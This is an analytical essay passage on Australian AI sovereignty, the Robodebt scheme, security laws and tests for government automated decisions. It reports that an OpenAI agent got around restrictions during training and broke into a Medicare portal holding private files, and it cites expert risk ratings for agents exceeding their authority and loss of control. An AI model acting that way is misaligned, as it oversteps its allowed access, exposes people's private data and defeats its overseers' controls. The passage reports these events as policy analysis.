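Australia cannot afford to develop a frontier model but could afford a less advanced one. Merchant cites an estimate of about US$500 billion for frontier development, while the United States Studies Centre expects training a single model to cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. The most detailed Australian plan, for government-owned "AI factories", would cost A$4.5–5 billion over five years, about half of what the government announced for REDSPICE over ten years.

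Merchant argues that the spending would have no strategic benefit, because an Australian model would be too weak to replace a frontier model during a cut-off and more expensive than an imported one the rest of the time. This is too sweeping, because the gap in capability matters more for some jobs than for others. In the task that led to the June order, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models, could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. Yet Anthropic says Mythos 5 outperforms every other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An older model could probably keep translating intercepts, but it would be a poor substitute when the job is to find unknown flaws before an attacker does.

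That also weakens the case for training an Australian model from scratch. A fallback for routine work has to be under Australian control, but an existing open model might be enough. However, developers may stop releasing good open models, or the best may come from China, which Merchant rules out as a supplier for national security work.

Delays in getting new models already look normal. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and the White House at first limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a few approved American organisations. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, expects an informal licensing system with no consistent rules. The Tunisian site Noqta (2026), a weak source for this, reports that Lutnick's letter allowed for the controls to return if "circumstances change".

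An Australian agency is less likely to lose access during a crisis to a system it already relies on, but that loss would do far more harm. Washington would have little reason to cut off an ally fighting beside it. The risk is greater if the two governments disagree about the crisis, or if chips run short and American companies serve their home market first. That risk justifies paying for fallbacks in a few essential systems, but not replacing American AI throughout the public service.

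### Whether hosting gives Australia bargaining power

Australian experts disagree most sharply about whether hosting foreign companies' AI training would benefit national security. Bradshaw told the inquiry that ASD learns about abnormal behaviour by AI systems largely from the media and voluntary conversations. If companies trained their models in Australia, she suggested, the government could require early access to test them. Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, told The Queenslander that letting a foreign company train models in Australia would bring "absolutely no benefit" to national security.

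Early testing would have the benefit Bradshaw describes, but it would not stop the US government from ordering an American company to withdraw a model. The companies also seem to be in the stronger bargaining position so far. An OpenAI executive warned that the company could not invest in Australian training centres under current copyright law. A leaked document showed that the Australian government, before it had secured a training site, was considering a concession under which creators would have to opt out of AI training.

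The balance might shift once the hardware was in place. But Merchant thinks it would be incoherent for a close ally to threaten to withhold its assets, so Australia would have to rely on being valuable and trusted. The comparison with Taiwan is also weak, because Taiwanese companies have the skill to make the chips. A July commentary at the Lowy Institute warns that Australia could supply the land, electricity and water while others kept the technology and strategic control. Australia's best chance to demand reserved computing power or early testing is before it approves the sites, while the companies still need its land and grid connections.

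## How government should limit its own use of AI

Even an AI system that Australia built and controlled entirely could harm Australians if their government misused it. The second half of *Threat, tool, temptation* argues that this danger gets too little attention. According to Geomastery, Australians talk constantly about AI as a threat and as a tool, but almost never about the temptation it offers the state, which is "decisions without decision-makers".

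The essay argues that an agency can save time and money by automating decisions because it can then shorten or drop the steps that citizens rely on to hold it to account. When an official decides a case by hand, someone reviews the file, uses discretion if the case is unusual, gives reasons and answers an appeal. The essay concludes that every benefit of AI requires the state to "see more, decide faster, and explain less".

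The word "every" makes the essay's claim too broad. The independent MP Kate Chaney points out in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* (2026) that few people object when a computer works out their Medicare rebate after a visit to the doctor. Software that transcribes a phone call or finds a missing form saves time without affecting the decision. The essay's point holds for systems that decide a person's case, or that staff are too busy to question.

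### What went wrong in Robodebt

The essay's main example is Robodebt, which involved no machine learning. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the social services minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to a summary of the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* report. It aimed to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly across the 26 fortnights of the year.

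Welfare entitlements depended on what people earned in each fortnight, so averaging their earnings could create a debt they did not owe. For example, someone might earn $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. For simplicity, assume the full benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
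|---|---|---|
| Each of 13 fortnights in work | $1,600 | $800 |
| Each of 13 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $275 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $3,575 |
| Supposed debt | $0 | $4,225 |

Annual income is $20,800 in both columns. The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but would need pay records from years earlier to prove it.

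The scheme ran for four and a half years, from July 2015 to November 2019, and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The essay therefore exaggerates when it says that the legal fiction lasted "the better part of a decade". The essay's verdict is close to the Royal Commission's, which the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes: "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Commission also found it remarkable how little interest there seemed to be in whether the scheme was lawful. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the scheme's net cost at about A$565 million.

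Geomastery blames the institutions for Robodebt, because the scheme continued despite internal doubts, outside warnings, defeats in tribunals and changes of minister. That is mostly right, but the software mattered too, because a department working out each debt by hand would have had difficulty repeating the same mistake 400,000 times.

### Security laws and the National AI Plan

According to the essay, Robodebt should have ended the habit of trusting the state to restrain itself. It describes a "three-decade legislative ratchet" in security law, although its examples cover only about ten years:

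- A 2015 law makes telecommunications companies keep records of their customers' communications.
- The Assistance and Access Act 2018 lets authorities compel companies to help them get around encryption.
- The Identify and Disrupt Act 2021 lets authorities take over online accounts and alter data.
- The Cyber Security Act 2024 makes businesses report ransomware payments.
- The social media minimum-age law, in force since December 2025, leads platforms to check how old their users are.

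Each law answered a real problem. Police wanted access to evidence that suspects had encrypted or moved online, ministers wanted to know how often companies paid ransoms, and parents worried about what social media did to their children. The essay grants that each measure has "a defensible rationale". It objects that reasonable steps add up, that Parliament passed several of them in the last sitting fortnight of a year, and that Parliament never winds any of them back. The list of laws is better evidence that the measures add up than that none are wound back, because the essay doesn't follow what later reviews or amendments did to each law.

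Geomastery also calls Australia "uniquely unconstrained" among comparable democracies because it has no bill of rights. "Uniquely" is debatable, since New Zealand's parliament can override its bill of rights, but Australians do have unusually little to rely on in court. The challenge to the social media law rests on an implied freedom of political communication, which the essay describes as the only slender protection in the constitution.

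The essay contrasts these laws with the National AI Plan of December 2025. It argues that Australian governments regulate first and fastest where technology strengthens the citizen against the state, and hold back where it strengthens the state or the platforms. As evidence of the latter, it reports that the plan "explicitly rejected mandatory guardrails", did not require labels on AI-generated content and set up a safety institute with no power to compel anyone.

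Most of this is accurate. The plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, relies on existing law, offers businesses voluntary guidance on labelling and assigns monitoring, testing and advice to the AI Safety Institute. But the chapter never mentions mandatory guardrails, and in it the government promises that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed. The government rejected guardrails more quietly than the essay suggests, which is arguably worse. According to Henry Fraser, a legal researcher at Queensland University of Technology, a consultation lasting two and a half years found existing laws inadequate and produced a proposal for basic duties of fairness, accountability and transparency in high-impact uses of AI. Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, writes that the government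 abandoned it "with almost no explanation".

The contrast with security law was never as clear as the essay makes it. The social media law restricts platforms, and within a day of it taking effect the government had sent compulsory notices to ten companies. Since the essay appeared, the government has also abandoned its light regulation of AI developers. *Australian AI Update*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the July 2026 move to mandatory standards as a reversal. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further by announcing an AI safety regulator.

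An AI agent built by OpenAI broke into a Medicare statistics portal in June. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties that the planned rules would place on AI companies: securing their models, reducing major risks, reporting cyber incidents, allowing independent assessment, publishing safety frameworks and keeping up with changing standards. None of these limits what a federal agency may do with AI, so the essay's criticism of the state's own conduct still stands.

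Rules for agencies have moved much more slowly. The Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automation in government services and a body to audit automated decisions, and the government accepted both in November 2023, according to UTS (2023). In July 2026 ministers were still promising to "develop a framework" in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*.

### Outsourced judgement

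Geomastery attributes both Australia's dependence on foreigners and its weak limits on the state to what it calls outsourced judgement. Australia has relied on others for manufacturing, security and digital infrastructure, and is now starting to hand over analysis, drafting, advice and decisions to foreign models. The essay argues that judgement is a capability and that "capabilities atrophy when unused".

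The comparison works for skills but less well for responsibility. A country that closes its car factories loses the ability to make cars, whereas an official who uses a model to draft a brief can still check it, reject it and answer for it. Whether the skill survives depends on how the office uses the model. A manager could have staff decide a sample of cases without the model and compare their results with its output, which would keep people in practice and show where the model goes wrong.

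The essay then argues that a democracy's most critical infrastructure is its people's shared ability to perceive, verify, deliberate and decide. This matters strategically, it says, because deterrence depends on an adversary believing that a society can see clearly, decide together, endure harm and strike back. A society that can't agree on what is true will look weak in all four respects. Hostile AI attacks these shared abilities from outside and careless use of AI at home wears them down, yet no regulator protects them and they appear on no register of critical assets.

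This is a persuasive reason to invest in courts, tribunals and capable public servants, but it would be dangerous as a proposal for regulation. Government can impose duties on the owner of a power station, but nobody owns public debate, and an agency responsible for protecting it would need some power over what people say. The essay's own account of security law is a good reason not to create such an agency.

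Seebeck's signed work suggests a safer approach. Her 2023 essay asked about secrecy in cyber policy because she saw transparency, public accountability and privacy as "essential to resilience in a democracy". She also asked whether civilians should run some cyber work, but did not say what powers they would need.

The government's response to the Medicare breach partly fits her view. The AI Safety Institute, which would assess companies' models, is part of the civilian industry department. But the government published only the 18 recommendations from its rapid review of the incident, and Albanese suggested that it withheld the full report for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

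### Testing a system that flags welfare claims

The essay proposes two tests for the state's power over citizens, in addition to its tests for sovereignty and the alliance. The first is that any new digital power should be reversible and reciprocal, meaning that it should expire unless Parliament renews it, and that citizens should be able to see more of the state as the state sees more of them. The second, the "Robodebt question", applies to any government use of AI: where in the process is a human with authority, knowledge and personal accountability, and "could a tribunal find them?"

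Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to flag claims for possible overpayment. Of 100,000 claims, 2,000 contain an overpayment. The system flags 1,600 of these, but it also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 correct claims, or 5 per cent. About three quarters of its 6,500 flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies about 95 per cent of all claims correctly. These errors take up staff time if the agency treats a flag as a reason to look at the file, but if it treats a flag as a debt, it will demand money from people who were not overpaid, as Robodebt did.

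To help the system pass the reversibility test, Parliament could make the law behind it lapse after three years. The agency would need to keep staff who can check claims by hand, because otherwise Parliament would have to renew the system or leave the work undone. The agency would also need to be able to reverse individual decisions, so it should not recover money until a person has confirmed the debt.

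Reciprocity is harder to define, since nobody can measure whether visibility grows "in proportion". In a practical version, the agency would tell claimants that software had flagged them, which fortnights looked wrong and what records the system had used. It would also publish how many flags the software had raised and how many staff had overturned. It could reasonably show its exact thresholds only to an independent auditor, because people who cheat would use them.

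The Robodebt question is whether a reviewing officer has authority, knowledge and accountability, and a system can fail on any one of these. The officer has authority only if they can cancel a flag. Knowledge means deciding from pay records rather than simply deferring to a score that nobody can explain. Accountability means signing the decision.

Some existing systems already seem to fail because the people involved have no authority over the result. Chaney reports that a human assessor enters the data for aged care packages but cannot change the amount that the program calculates. A tribunal that disagrees can only order a new assessment, after which the program recalculates the amount. Chaney is promoting her own legislation, but her description is specific enough for the government to refute if it is wrong.

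Another case is closer to the hypothetical system. In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that some of the most severe automated welfare penalties would resume the following week. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to apply social security policy. The department promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates quoted in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) said it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

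Government should also take care over whom it holds personally accountable. In a 2019 article listed by Open Forum, Seebeck argued that building people's skills and their understanding of whole systems does more for cyber security than firing staff who make mistakes. A junior officer who must clear hundreds of flags a week would be an easy scapegoat. A tribunal should be able to identify the senior official who approved the system, set the workload and saw the error rates.

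Even then, the test does not address a problem reported in the essay, that Robodebt continued after tribunals ruled against it. Each ruling settled only one person's case. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, welfare law scholar Terry Carney finds that the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes. The agency in the example would need a rule that when a tribunal rejects its method, it must either appeal or stop using the method altogether.

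### Whether institutions or AI systems are the greater danger

All of this assumes that the main danger is a government misusing software that works as intended. A 2025 assessment by 64 experts in AI and governance concentrated instead on the AI systems. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how they applied the method of Britain's national risk assessment to five threats in Australia, including unreliable agents that users trust, agents that exceed their authority, and the misuse of open models.

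The experts gave top priority to the threat of AI helping people build biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks. They thought this was 40–50 per cent likely within five years and, if it happened, expected it to cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year in Australia. They put the chance of a developer losing control of a model at 10–20 per cent. Depending on the threat, 78 to 93 per cent of the experts called the government's measures inadequate.

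These figures are judgements about events that have rarely or never happened, so the ranking is more useful than the percentages. The threshold for harm was also low, at more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs. Robodebt's net cost was about 28 times that sum, so it would have qualified on cost, yet none of the five threats describes a government using a reliable system unlawfully. The essay has the opposite gap, as it covers the threats from AI only briefly, with little on models that act against their makers' wishes.

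One difference between the two dangers is whether a flawless AI system would have prevented the harm. Robodebt would still have happened, because its software did exactly what officials intended. A flawless system would have prevented the Medicare breach, in which an OpenAI model got around restrictions during training and reached a section of the portal that held private files. No accountable official in Canberra could have stopped the breach, because the agent belonged to a foreign company.

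Institutions still made the Medicare case worse. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, and then wrote to a generic email address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* also connects the two dangers, warning agencies that frontier AI increases the risk from known vulnerabilities, old systems and poor security habits, all of which agencies could have fixed earlier.

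Michael Shoebridge puts more weight on the technology. In *Australia's AI complacency* (2026), he argues that developers can't contain their own models, that power in cyber security has passed from state agencies to companies, and that a new coordinating office in Canberra would not solve these problems. If he is right, a government that only restrained its own use of AI would be poorly defended.

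The essay's tests address the right problem for welfare, policing and other decisions about citizens, where institutions are a greater danger than AI systems and their developers. The systems and developers are the greater danger when it comes to hacking, weapons and loss of control. The essay claims that temptation will matter most in determining whether Australia stays both secure and democratic, which is plausible for democracy but much less so for security. Both dangers are also present when an agency lets an unreliable AI agent act on its behalf. If the flagging system could suspend payments by itself, the agency would need both a better model and an official able to switch the system off.

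### Tests without money or legal force

The essay argues that two decades of recommendations for more funding, coordination and strategies have failed, so it offers tests instead. A sceptic could reply that a minister can ignore a test even more easily than a recommendation. The essay doesn't specify who must apply the tests or what happens to a system that fails them.

Funding determines whether human review is a real check on the system. If a careful review takes an hour, the 6,500 flags in the example need about four full-time officers for a year. If the agency allows five minutes for each, one officer can finish in four months but will mostly approve whatever the system suggests, even though there is still a human in the loop. The AI Safety Institute has a similar problem on a larger scale, with $29.9 million over four years, which Fraser considers too little for the work government expects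 of it.

Budgets get more serious treatment in Seebeck's signed articles than in the newsletter's essay. In March 2021 she argued that budget rules were eroding the government's capacity to manage technology, and a month later she wrote that new funding measures would help but would not solve the problem on their own. The newsletter has since become more concrete too. Geomastery's *A harder target* proposes that the federal government provide automated cyber defence to small organisations and accept liability if an automated change takes a treatment plant offline.

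A bill that Chaney introduced on 7 September 2026 could give such limits legal force. According to OPAX's machine-written summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require agencies to assess the risks before they automate significant decisions, explain those decisions to the people affected and let a human override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register of systems and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, audit them. The bill would write much of the Robodebt question into law, but Chaney, an independent MP, needs the government's support to pass it.

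In the meantime, a senator can still put the tests to an official at a hearing, and an auditor can use them to decide what to inspect. But Robodebt continued despite years of good questions. A 2019 court ruling that the scheme was unlawful finally forced the government to repay or cancel the debts, as Context reports.
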